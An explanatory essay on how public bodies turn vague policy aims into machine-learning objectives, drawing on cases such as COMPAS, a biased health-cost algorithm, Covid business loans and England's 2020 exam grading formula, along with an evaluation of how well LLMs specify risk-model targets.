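# Setting the Objective of Machine Learning in Public Decisions, and Who Decides It

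## What the objective of a public algorithm is

Public authorities use algorithms to help decide who waits for trial in jail, whose tax return gets an audit, which homeless people get housing and which jobseekers get extra support. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021) uses "algorithm" to mean any technology that relies on machine learning or explicitly programmed rules to inform or carry out government action. In machine learning, software learns patterns from records of past cases instead of following rules written by hand, but someone still has to give it an exact measure of success.

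Public policies rarely come with a measurable objective. Legislators and officials often back the same programme for different reasons, and they describe its purpose in words like "need" or "public safety", leaving others to decide how to measure it. The policy aim is what a public body says or assumes a programme is for, before anyone turns it into a measure. The objective is what developers then build the system to achieve. They set it by choosing which outcome the system predicts, how much weight to give each kind of error and what constraints to impose. Many disputes over public algorithms are about how the aim was turned into an objective, and who had the right to decide that.

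### Learning from past cases

The usual method is supervised learning. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) explains it through hiring. A police force might have a spreadsheet with one row for each officer it hired in the past. Some columns hold what the force knew when the person applied, and one, called the target variable or label, holds how the person later performed. A program called the trainer searches for the formula that best predicts the label from the other columns. That formula, called the screener, takes a new applicant's details and returns a score.

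People choose the rows, the columns and the label. The data then largely determine how much weight each column gets. A degree probably counts if graduates performed much better than other officers, but handedness gets no weight if left-handed officers performed as well as right-handed ones. The developers then test the screener on a hold-out set, records they kept out of the training, because a formula can fit the quirks of old cases and still fail on new ones.

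Passing that test shows only that the screener predicts the label. If the force uses arrests as its measure of a good officer, even an accurate ranking will favour applicants likely to make many arrests over those who would build rapport with a neighbourhood. Arrests are then a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one people care about. Problem formulation, the steps that turn a policy aim into a prediction task, is therefore partly policy-making, even when a data scientist does it alone.

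### From a prediction to a decision

A prediction is a number, such as a 20% chance that a defendant will miss a court date. To get from there to a decision, someone has to add a view of what is at stake. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, separate the ingredients with two toy choices: whether to carry an umbrella under a cloudy sky, and whether to pay for a rain dance in a drought. Write X₀ for the action, Y for the outcome (rain) and π for the payoff function, a rule that assigns a value to every combination of the two. The gain from changing the action is

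dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the action's direct effect on the payoff π, given the weather, and estimating it requires a forecast. The term ∂Y/∂X₀ is the action's effect on the weather, and estimating it requires causal evidence. Umbrellas do not affect rain, so a forecast is enough to decide whether to carry one. A rain dance is worth nothing unless it brings rain, so a forecast does not help in deciding whether to hold one. Both decisions depend on π, which the paper takes as known. That assumption is harmless for umbrellas, but in many public programmes people disagree about π itself.

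The paper's medical example is hip and knee replacement, which makes sense only if the patient lives long enough to benefit. The researchers predicted which patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, would die between one and twelve months after surgery. In their simulation, giving the operations of the riskiest tenth to lower-risk patients would avert 10,512 futile procedures and redirect $158 million a year. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. That is between three and four people left waiting for each futile operation avoided, and the forecast alone can't determine whether the trade is worth making.

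### Where the objective sits

Those 38,533 patients are false positives, cases that a system flags but that would not have had the outcome. A false negative is a case that the system does not flag but that does have the outcome. The cost ratio is how many times worse an authority considers one error than the other. It determines the threshold, which is the predicted probability above which the authority acts. Suppose a false negative is k times as bad as a false positive. For a person with predicted probability p, doing nothing has an expected cost of k × p, and acting has an expected cost of 1 − p. Acting therefore has the lower expected cost when p exceeds 1/(1 + k). The threshold is one half if k is 1 and one fifth if k is 4.

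A decision threshold of one half is not neutral. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) defends it only where the two errors do equal harm and the prediction model is correctly specified. *Machine learning and the myth of neutral decision making* (Manley, 2020) complains that developers often weight errors equally without discussion. Manley contrasts this with a tool from Durham Constabulary and the University of Cambridge, whose designers gave more weight to "dangerous" errors, such as bailing someone who goes on to reoffend violently, than to "cautious" ones. The tool makes about twice as many cautious errors as dangerous ones, a balance that people can see and challenge.

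Sometimes the budget sets the threshold instead. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) separates thresholds based on predictive performance and how bad each kind of error is from thresholds that match capacity. If caseworkers can see 200 people a month, the cut-off falls at the 200th highest score. It moves when the agency hires or loses staff, even if the agency's view of the errors hasn't changed. Equal treatment is another common constraint, such as a rule that the same proportion of each group must get bail. It also has to be specified, because fairness has several mathematical definitions, as Manley points out, and many of them cannot be met at the same time.

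The last choice is which actions to consider. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, note that researchers often reduce a bail hearing to "release or detain", when a court might also send text reminders, pay for transport or arrange childcare. A 20% risk of missing court is a good reason to send someone a text reminder, but a poor reason to jail them.

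The choice of action also affects which prediction is useful. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) contrasts targeting people by how badly they would fare without help, E[Y(0) | X], with targeting them by how much help would change their outcome, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]. Here X is what the agency knows about a person, and Y(1) and Y(0) are that person's outcomes with and without the intervention. The people at highest risk are not necessarily those who gain most. Austria's employment service faced this problem when it sorted jobseekers by their risk of long-term unemployment, gave priority to the middle group and limited support for those at either end. *Bridging the Gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2023) notes that labour-market programmes work differently even for people with the same score. It adds that an agency that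 favours high-risk jobseekers may believe that early help works best for them or simply that they deserve more of it. A risk score fits the second belief much better than the first, because it doesn't estimate how much help would change a person's outcome.

### One loan and two firms

The economist Diane Coyle (2020), in *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, asks whether government help for businesses hit by the pandemic should go to those with the most employees or to those most likely to repay. An invented example shows why the choice matters. A government has money for one loan of £100,000. Firm A has 40 jobs and a 60% chance of repaying, while Firm B has 10 jobs and a 95% chance. The example assumes that a firm without the loan closes, that the loan saves every job at the firm that gets it, and that a firm that defaults repays nothing.

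| Rule | Firm A | Firm B | Loan goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save jobs | 40 | 10 | A |
| Maximise repayment | 60% | 95% | B |
| Jobs plus repayment chance in percentage points | 100 | 105 | B |
| Jobs plus repayment chance as a fraction of one | 40.6 | 10.95 | A |
| Each measure rescaled from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), then averaged | 50 | 50 | Tie |
| Value of jobs at £1,000 each, minus expected loss | £0 | £5,000 | B |
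| Value of jobs at £2,000 each, minus expected loss | £40,000 | £15,000 | A |

An official who says "weigh both equally" might mean any of the last five rows. Writing 60% as 0.6 changes who gets the money, even though the two mean the same thing. The result of rescaling depends on who else applies, even though the method looks more principled. If a third firm applies with 10 jobs and a 20% chance of repaying, it beats neither A nor B on either measure, but it breaks their tie by raising A's score from 50 to 77 while B's stays at 50.

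Pricing jobs in pounds at least makes the choice explicit. Choosing firm A over firm B saves 30 more jobs but adds £35,000 in expected losses, so A is the better choice only if a saved job is worth more than about £1,170. Somebody has to decide what a saved job is worth, because loan records can't show it, however many there are.

In *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, updated in 2024, the British government tells civil servants not to add scores on different scales directly, and not to set weights by general importance alone. Safety matters a great deal in a family car, for example, but it should count for little in the choice if all the cars being compared are about equally safe. The weights are still a judgement, which stakeholders are to agree in a workshop according to how much the gap between the best and worst options on each criterion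 matters to them. In a worked example, raising the weight on one criterion from 50% to 60%, and reducing two others to make room, swaps the top two options.

Even "save jobs" is not fully definite, because the number of jobs a loan saves depends on what the firm would do without it. If A would have kept 35 of its 40 workers without a loan, rather than closing as assumed above, the loan would save 5 jobs at A and 10 at B, so it would go to B instead of A under the same rule.

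Britain's Bounce Back Loan Scheme, which provided emergency loans to businesses during Covid, shows that a government can run a scheme without settling its objective. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, found that the government had put speed of payment above almost every other consideration and lacked more detailed objectives. A UK Parliament committee likewise found no clear objectives or measures of success. The watchdog's later update, *The Bounce Back Loan Scheme* (2021), reported that lenders had issued 1.5 million loans worth £47 billion. The responsible department estimated that £17 billion would be lost on loans that borrowers would not repay, though this figure was highly uncertain. London Economics' *Supporting businesses during times of crisis* (2025), a later evaluation of Britain's Covid loan guarantee schemes together, credits them with preventing about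 100,000 business closures and 600,000 job losses, and puts benefits at between 1.24 and 3.78 times costs. Someone who cares mainly about repayment and someone who cares mainly about jobs can accept all these figures and still disagree about whether the lending was well designed.

### What is different about a public body

Companies face trade-offs too, but Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues note that they can often use a simple measure such as return on investment. A tax authority choosing whom to audit wants to raise revenue and deter evasion, and it has to stay within its budget. In some commercial uses, the company and the people affected also share an interest. Coyle points out that a bank and its customers both want to stop fraud. A defendant and a court don't share an interest in this way in a bail decision.

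The state can also compel people, so a defendant cannot switch courts the way a borrower turned down by one bank can try another. Levy and colleagues add that this burden falls more heavily on poorer people, and especially people of colour, who deal with government agencies more than others do, partly because they have fewer private alternatives. These groups often come under algorithmic systems without notice or any chance to opt out.

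Those who hold that power have a duty to give reasons. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, holds that someone facing an adverse decision should be able to see the evidence and reasons for it and mount a defence. Lazar thinks the duty is owed mainly to the political community as a whole, so a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether those in power are using it properly. A ministry that refuses firm B should therefore be able to state the value it placed on a job, and why, as well as the firm's score. Lazar extends these demands to private companies when they govern people and the stakes are high, as social media platforms do when they police speech, so the difference between public and private is one of degree.

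### Specified, agreed, authorised

Three questions about an objective are easy to confuse. The first is whether it is specified precisely enough that a stranger with the data could work out, for example, which firm gets a loan. The second is whether the people with a stake in it agree on it. The third is whether someone entitled to set it did so.

An objective can be specified, agreed or authorised without being all three. If a contractor finds no instruction in the file and enters £2,000 as the value of a job, the objective is fully specified and perhaps nobody would object to it, but no one with the right to choose it did so. If parliament passes the same figure by a narrow majority, the objective has authority, but nearly half the chamber rejects it. Ministers might also agree on simple eligibility rules, as Coyle observes they can, without deciding whether the scheme exists to save jobs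 or to protect the taxpayer. The scheme would then have agreement and authority but no specified aim.

A precise objective can even hide who is responsible for a decision. When Stanford Medical Center's system for allocating Covid-19 vaccines put senior administrators ahead of frontline staff, personnel there blamed a "very complex algorithm". Levy and colleagues reply that the system had correctly applied the rules that decision-makers gave it. A system that works correctly can still be unacceptable to people who disagree with its goal, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is true even if it satisfies every fairness measure.

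Lazar argues that it matters who sets a goal even when the goal is good, whereas some philosophers think that whoever uses power wisely has all the right they need. For Lazar, power must serve the right ends, be used in the right way, and be held by people with the right to use it. In the case of governing power, Lazar takes the last condition to mean that the governed have democratically authorised those people. Without that authorisation, the governed are not the equals of those who rule them and do not control the terms they live under. Lazar allows that a good enough end may outweigh this objection, but not that it removes it. One of Lazar's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that informs bail decisions in the United States. The chief executive of Northpointe, which owns it, could tell its engineers to adopt one definition of fairness over another and so affect decisions in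 dozens of jurisdictions. Before such software, nobody could affect decisions so widely except through legislatures and courts.

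## How a policy aim becomes a training target

COMPAS counts a defendant as a reoffender if the police arrest them for a new misdemeanour or felony within two years, as Jacobs and Wallach (2019) note in *Measurement and Fairness*. The policy aim is public safety, but the software predicts arrest within that period. Its developers could have counted only violent offences or only convictions, or used a six-month period, and each alternative would have changed some defendants' scores.

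The table shows the same steps for a child-welfare hotline, whose staff decide which reports about children to investigate. The choices are invented but typical.

| Step | A possible choice | Who often makes it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep children safe | Legislators, agency heads | Protecting children can conflict with keeping families together |
| Concept | Risk of harm if nobody investigates | Managers, or the data team by default | The team skips this step and starts from the data it has |
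| Recorded proxy | Another report about the same child | Data team | Some families attract more reports than others for the same conduct |
| Population | Children reported in the past five years | Data team | The data omit families whom nobody reported |
| Time window | Six months after the call | Data team | Harm in the seventh month counts as safety |
| Loss function | Average error over all children | Data scientist, or the software's default | Many minor cases can outweigh a few grave ones |
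| Threshold | Investigate the riskiest 20% | Managers, or the staffing budget | The cut-off follows staff numbers instead of danger |
| Action | Send an investigator | Agency | A family that needed childcare gets an investigation |

Teams rarely take these steps in order. When they can't find data for one step, they go back and change an earlier one, so the records on hand can determine the concept.

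### Negotiating a target

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) studied how a business goal became a training target. One of them worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company for six months in 2017 and interviewed colleagues more than 50 times. A subsidiary sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. It was worried about losing dealers, so its project manager asked for better "leads", the trade's word for these would-be borrowers.

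Staff disagreed about what made a sales lead good. Some looked at salary, others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on whether a particular dealer would finance the person, so the task became matching people to dealers. But few dealers told the company whom they had approved. The team turned instead to credit scores, which it had for only about a tenth of leads, and only as ranges. The common view in the market was that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting financing, so the team defined a good lead as someone with a score over 500. Many people were in the 476 to 525 range, and the best models did little better than chance at predicting which of them were above 500. Free tax data didn't help. The team decided not to buy better data because it couldn't tell whether the data would help before paying for it, and the project stopped two months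 later.

By then a credit score was a proxy for a dealer's decision, which was itself a proxy for the quality of a lead. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a later study of how data scientists construct target variables, uses the term "swapping" for changing the outcome because data are lacking. Swapping is one of five strategies the study lists for reformulating a prediction task.

The swap affected borrowers as well as the company. Matching gave almost everyone some chance of reaching a dealer, but under the cut-off a person with a score of 480 might never reach one. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was fairer, since it would have reproduced any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, and a cut-off might have sent dealers customers they used to overlook. Nobody on the team openly debated the ethics of the choice, which depended heavily on the available data and the price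 of more data. If a benefits office worked this way, its data team could change who counts as needy without anyone deciding to change the policy.

### Whether a measure captures its concept

Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as need, risk or the quality of teaching. Jacobs and Wallach borrow their methods. They call the thing being measured a construct, and the formula that links it to recorded data a measurement model. The simplest measurement model treats the construct and the data as equal, for example by taking a person's income as their social and economic status. Developers often adopt such a model without noticing that they have made an assumption.

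One check is reliability, meaning that the measure gives similar results when the construct hasn't changed. A model that rated New York teachers by their pupils' test results gave one experienced teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though teaching rarely changes that much in a year.

A measure is valid if it captures the right thing, and establishing this takes several checks. A measure should cover the whole construct and nothing else. Arrests fail on both counts as a measure of crime, because they include false arrests and leave out crimes that never lead to an arrest. A measure should also agree with other sound measures of the same construct. Another teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents, which is a reason to doubt the score. But agreement can mislead when measures share a flaw, and COMPAS would probably agree with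 other risk tools that also rely on arrests. Further checks ask whether the measure has picked up something else, such as race, and whether it relates as expected to facts outside the formula. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree that people have to argue for.

A hold-out test can't replace these checks, because a label that is wrong in the training data is wrong in the test data too.

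The checks can show that a measure fits one understanding of "need" badly, but not which of two understandings to use. Jacobs and Wallach regard disagreement over that choice as a disagreement about values, and want people to argue it openly as such. When people argue it through competing formulas, those the system affects find it harder to take part. One can tell a disagreement about values from one about measurement by asking whether the parties would still disagree if the measure were perfect.

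### Health costs and health needs

A well-known failure of a proxy comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose patients for "high-risk care management". According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, these programmes give chronically ill people specially trained nurses and extra primary-care visits, in the hope of preventing serious complications and so reducing costs. The software ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost, a convenient measure because costs were already in the billing records. Liu and colleagues attribute this choice less to naivety than to the fact that hospitals collect data in order to get paid.

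Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of these products with rare inside access. By industry estimates, tools of this type cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

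The software was predicting costs well. Black patients had more disease on average, which raised their costs, but unequal access to care meant that less was spent on them than on White patients with the same conditions. A model that predicts cost accurately for both groups will therefore understate how ill Black patients are, so improving the cost predictions would not have fixed the problem.

To see how much the bias mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally healthy, according to a summary by NIHCM, a health-care research foundation. In the simulation, the Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

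The manufacturer repeated the analysis on more than 3.5 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined cost with the number of active chronic conditions, a measure of health. The new label reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same risk score by 84% according to HealthExec, a trade publication, and by 86% according to Chicago Booth.

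The study is strong evidence that the choice of label can matter more than the choice of algorithm, but it doesn't show that the new label is right for every purpose. An insurer that wants to save money has a reason to care about cost, although a patient's expected cost is not the amount a nurse could save. Someone also has to decide how to weight cost and illness in the combined label. Patients who seldom see a doctor may have fewer diagnoses on file, so even a count of chronic conditions can understate illness among people with poor access to care.

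### Whose records, and from when

Even a sound label can mislead when the people in the training data differ from the people the tool assesses. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk tool built from 1.5 million cases in 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those cases. A score that meant high risk in the training data corresponds to a much lower risk there, and courts detain too many people. The lender Upstart has repayment data only on people who got a loan. Allegheny County's child-welfare tool, in Pennsylvania, relies on records of public services, so it has little data on families who can pay for private therapy or insurance.

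The time window also causes errors. Britain's Universal Credit system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up wages over a month that began when they made their claim. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so receive less benefit. Jacobs and Wallach point out that a reliability check would have exposed the fault by moving the start date and seeing whether the same person's calculated income changed.

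Records also go out of date. Liu and colleagues cite the worry that risk tools trained before bail reforms make "zombie predictions", which overstate risk because they don't reflect the reforms' effects. A random test set can hide this problem because it mixes old and new cases. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, therefore insist on training models on earlier cases and testing them on later ones, which is closer to how an agency will use them.

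### Risk under past decisions, risk under a new one

Old records are also flawed because officials were already acting on the cases. Suppose a hotline has dealt with 100 children whose records are identical. Staff investigated 80 of the cases and later received another report about 8 of those children. They left the other 20 alone and received another report about 8 of them too. The recorded risk across all 100 children is 16%, but the risk without an investigation is 8 in 20, or 40%. If the agency's rule is to investigate above 25%, staff who follow a model trained on all 100 records will leave such children alone, because past investigations protected them. Similarly, Wang and colleagues recount that a hospital model rated patients with asthma as low risk because doctors had been sending them to intensive care.

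In symbols, a model trained on everyone estimates E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome, while the hotline needs E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome without an investigation. Let T be 1 if staff investigated and 0 if they did not. Then

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

so the team can train on the uninvestigated cases alone, provided that two assumptions hold. Among children with the same record, the decision to investigate must have had nothing to do with how much danger they were in. Staff must also have left some children with each kind of record uninvestigated, or there is nothing to learn from. If staff heard something alarming on the phone, never entered it in the record and investigated those cases, the true figure in the example is above 40%.

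Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, handle this problem when asked to build a risk model. Analysts seem inclined to accept what such systems suggest. In an Anthropic trial that Zhang and Coston cite, 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

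The test collected 9,240 responses from 11 OpenAI and Anthropic models, six from an earlier set and five newer. Each request described a task in child welfare, health care or employment, and included a data dictionary and ten sample rows. Seven versions of the prompt gave different amounts of guidance. The table shows how often the models' code used a suitable method to estimate the outcome without intervention.

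| Guidance in the prompt | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the task and data | Earlier | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain account of how decisions affect outcomes and when staff will use the predictions | Earlier | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Exact target, assumption and method | Earlier | 99% | 100% | 99% |
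| | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The low figures in the top rows partly reflect the request, which never said that the agency wanted the risk without intervention. But an official in a hurry might well ask the same way. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses with no guidance, the explanation acknowledged the problem but the code did not fix it. Most of those responses warned that the predictions were not of risk without intervention, so a careful reader could have caught the mismatch. Zhang and Coston suspect that the employment results were better because the data come from a famous study that may have been in the models' training data.

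With the newer models, a few plain sentences about the policy were enough to fix this error, so it is important that someone who knows the policy writes them. The health-care test also used cost as the outcome to predict, so a response could receive full marks and still repeat the mistake that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

### From a prediction to an action

The loss function is the measure of error that the trainer minimises, and the choice of function can change who gets help. Suppose ten patients have identical records, but nine go on to cost $1,000 each and one costs $91,000. The best prediction for patients like these is the mean, $10,000, if the trainer minimises squared error, and the median, $1,000, if it minimises absolute error. If a care programme ranks patients by predicted cost, this group will come ahead of patients who reliably cost $4,000 under squared error, but behind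 them under absolute error. A data scientist can make this choice just by accepting the software's default.

Thresholds can be equally hard to trace. Jurisdictions reproduce a grid that turns Public Safety Assessment scores into recommended release conditions, but Liu and colleagues found it unclear how the cut-offs were chosen.

Courts also use the same predictions for quite different actions. A high chance of missing court can count in favour of detention, but officials also use it to choose people for supervised release. Supervised release means electronic monitoring in Cook County, Illinois, while a pilot in Queens, New York, offered counsellors and social services. Detention stops a defendant from missing court but severely restricts their liberty. Monitoring may do little, or may lead to new breaches of its own conditions.

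### Fifteen months in Brazil

*Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how one government project made such choices between January 2025 and March 2026. Brazil's national participation platform had collected more than 60,000 proposals from the public, too many for officials to read, and a team working under a public-sector agreement tried to sort them by theme. The researchers went through 43 project records, including code, presentations and meeting notes, and interviewed six people involved.

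Of the 95 requirements and criteria identified for the system, the team had written down 38. Those 38 included none of the 17 criteria for whether the project was worthwhile. The government body that ran the platform had approved the use of AI but had not asked for it or made it a priority. Much of what the system had to do became clear only when people saw its output and objected.

Choosing the themes was the hardest part. A draft list passed between the government body, the technical team and the moderators, but when it seemed almost finished, someone said it was not at all what they wanted. The team then adapted a vocabulary that the federal administration already used. A former director of the government body considered it the best available, but complained that it was "the language of the administration, not the language of the citizen." For simplicity, the team allowed only two themes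 per proposal, although some belonged under three or four. *From Pre-labeling to Production* (Ferreira and Rocha, 2025), an earlier paper on the same project, describes using a language model to label the training data and comparing a sample of 200 labels with human judgements. The later study found no evidence of systematic review.

Nobody set the minimum accuracy officials would accept. One participant expected "a high hit rate" but admitted that the team had never defined one. Nobody evaluated whether the themes helped the officials meant to use them. The researchers also found no evidence that the final classifier was used on the platform.

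This account covers a single project, and its lead author worked on the team and conducted the interviews. Most of the records came from the technical side, and the researchers spoke to no citizens or ministry managers. Sorting suggestions is also much less serious than deciding who goes to jail. Still, the team did specify an objective before the people involved had agreed on what it was for.

### The case against predictive optimisation

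Wang and colleagues think that problems like these are built into a whole class of systems, which they call "predictive optimization". These systems use machine learning to predict a person's future and inform decisions about that person. COMPAS qualifies, but a hand-written benefits rule does not, and neither does a forecast of where crime will occur. They found 47 possible examples in 387 articles, reports and web pages, and studied eight in detail.

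Wang and colleagues raise seven objections and find at least partial evidence for each in all eight cases. Three have come up already: predictions don't show which action would help, proxies differ from what people care about, and the training data seldom match the people an agency uses the system on. The others are that social outcomes are hard to predict, that error rates differ between groups, that proper appeals would use up the promised savings, and that people change their behaviour to get a better score. The researchers also dispute the claim in *Prediction Policy Problems* that many decisions resemble choosing whether to carry an umbrella. They report finding no real case in which a forecast alone was enough to identify the best action. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can show otherwise.

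The gap between a policy aim and a training target is central to Wang and colleagues' argument. The aim may be impossible to measure, not precisely stated, or made up of several parts, as in university admissions. Sometimes the developer wants something different from the public, as when a police force wants more speeding tickets and residents want safer roads. Social scientists also work with imperfect proxies, but they mostly study groups, and an error that matters little in an average can deprive a particular defendant of their freedom. Wang and colleagues argue that better engineering can't remove this gap, and that claiming to have "optimised" a decision hides the political choice behind it.

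One reply is that every way of making these decisions relies on proxies. An income limit is a proxy for need, and so is a caseworker's impression. Wang and colleagues themselves set out Johnson and Zhang's argument that traditional eligibility rules often have vague goals, use crude categories and go untested. De Unánue and Sobrino argue that a model doesn't have to be perfect, only better than what the organisation does now. They cite a system for reducing pretrial jailing. Its developers compared it with the court service's existing rule, and it produced a smaller and more equitable jail population. In the health-care case, researchers could find the bias and remove most of it because the software had an explicit label. That would have been much harder with the private judgements of thousands of doctors.

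Wang and colleagues answer that agencies could also test their traditional rules, and that simple formulas staff can work out by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning. This weakens the case for complicated models, but it doesn't show that an agency should keep an untested rule when a model does better.

The more serious difficulty is that calling a model "better" requires a measure. De Unánue and Sobrino accept this and leave the choice of objective to the people with a stake in it. If everyone agrees that a care programme is for the sickest patients, comparing a model with the old rule can show whether the model is an improvement, and the presumption against the model looks too strong. If some think the programme is for the sickest patients and others think it is for saving money, they may disagree about which is better even when they look at the same comparison.

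## Whether automating a decision requires agreement on its aim

A hospital board whose members disagree about what a care programme is for can still run it for years, as long as nobody has to say which patients matter most. Diane Coyle and the machine-learning researcher Adrian Weller think that automation makes this silence hard to keep. The argument of Coyle and Weller (2020), in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges*, runs roughly as follows:

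1. Many public policies involve trade-offs between aims that nobody has stated.
2. A machine-learning system optimises a quantity, and its users have to specify what that quantity is.
3. Policy-makers who use such a system must therefore be more explicit about their objectives, which exposes the trade-offs.

They add that the public may have to debate the weights. In a Brookings essay published three months later, Coyle writes that the compromises behind many policies work "by politely ignoring inconvenient contradictions". Automation could therefore damage useful compromises.

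Neither text establishes the stronger claim that people must agree on an aim before a system can run.

### Agreeing on rules without agreeing on reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, explains how such compromises work in law. Judges who disagree about basic principles still have to decide cases together. They agree on the result and on a narrow reason for it, and leave the deeper question undecided. If they can't agree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

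*Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994), a lecture on the same idea, gives the example of a 60 mph speed limit. People can accept the limit, and that it applies to a driver called Jones, with hardly any theory of criminal punishment. They can also agree on a fixed definition of disability for a benefit without a theory of which disabled people deserve what. Coyle makes the same point about sentencing guidelines, which people can accept whether they think justice is about retribution or rehabilitation. Sunstein thinks such agreement saves time and also lets people who have to go on living together show each other respect, by not attacking one another's deepest commitments when a case doesn't require it.

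People can also agree on a principle without agreeing on what it requires. Legislators, for example, often agree that regulation should be "feasible" or leave "a margin of safety", and let an agency work out what those terms mean.

If people have agreed on a rule, a programmer can write it into software even if they disagree about its aim. A computer can apply a speed limit, for example, without anyone settling what punishment is for. Wang and colleagues distinguish software that applies a rule officials already had from software that develops a new rule from past cases. Coyle's claim that automating a loan scheme requires an objective is too broad, because a computer could apply eligibility criteria that ministers had accepted for different reasons.

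Disagreement about aims is harder to set aside when a system learns its own rule. Suppose a court wants software to recommend sentences. Someone who believes in rehabilitation would have it estimate which sentence most reduces reoffending. Someone who believes in retribution would want the sentence to fit the crime and would consider that estimate irrelevant. Although they could both sign the same guidelines, the software can't be trained on both of their preferred target variables.

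### England's school grades in 2020

Coyle's main example in the later essay is from that summer, after England had cancelled its school exams because of Covid. The exams regulator, Ofqual, had to arrange grades without them. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have got, and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual trusted the rankings more than the grades, because teachers tend to be optimistic. On the teachers' grades, 37.7% of entries for A levels, the exams that decide many university places, would have got an A or A*, compared with 25.2% the year before.

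Ofqual's method, which it describes in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), was a statistical formula and not a machine-learning system. For each subject in each school, it predicted the share of pupils who would reach a given grade or higher:

P = C + r(q − p)

C is the share of the school's recent pupils who reached that grade. The term q is the share of this year's pupils who would be expected to reach it given their earlier exam results, and p is the equivalent share for the recent pupils. The term r is the proportion of this year's pupils whose earlier results were on file. Suppose 10% of a school's recent history pupils got an A or better, so C is 10%. This year's class did slightly better in earlier exams, so q is 22% and p is 20%. With complete records, r is 1 and P is 12%. In a class of 25, leaving aside some later adjustments,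 the three pupils whom the teacher ranked highest get at least an A, and the fourth gets a lower grade, however good that pupil is.

The formula lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 A-level grades and raised about 2%, which brought the share at A or above down to 27.6%. Pupils got these results on 13 August. Four days later, after a public outcry, Ofqual told the exam boards to give everyone the higher of the two grades. *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) reports that 68% of A-level candidates then had at least one grade raised.

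Coyle blames a conflict between preventing grade inflation school by school and being fair to individuals. Strong pupils at schools with weak records lost out. Classes of fewer than five kept their teachers' grades, because the statistics were too weak to correct them, and classes of five to fifteen got a mixture. Coyle argues that this let affluent private schools, with their small classes, escape the downgrading. Ofqual's figures for the share of A-level entries at A or above give this some support:

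| Type of school or college | 2019 | 2020, using the formula | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective secondary | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further-education college | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Independent schools gained most in percentage points. Relative to where each group started, though, independent schools and comprehensives both rose by about a tenth, and colleges fell behind. After accounting for pupils' schools and subjects, Noden and colleagues also found no evidence that poorer pupils were more likely to have lost three or more grades in total. That finding doesn't answer Coyle's complaint, because the formula worked on whole schools and the study did not try to explain differences between them.

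Coyle is mistaken in one claim, that nobody had publicly stated the aim of preventing grade inflation. On 31 March, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson (2020), told Ofqual in *Direction under s 129(6) of the Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act* to keep the spread of grades similar to earlier years, as far as possible. The Department for Education published the letter online on 3 April as *Direction issued to the Chief Regulator of Ofqual* (2020), more than four months before results day.

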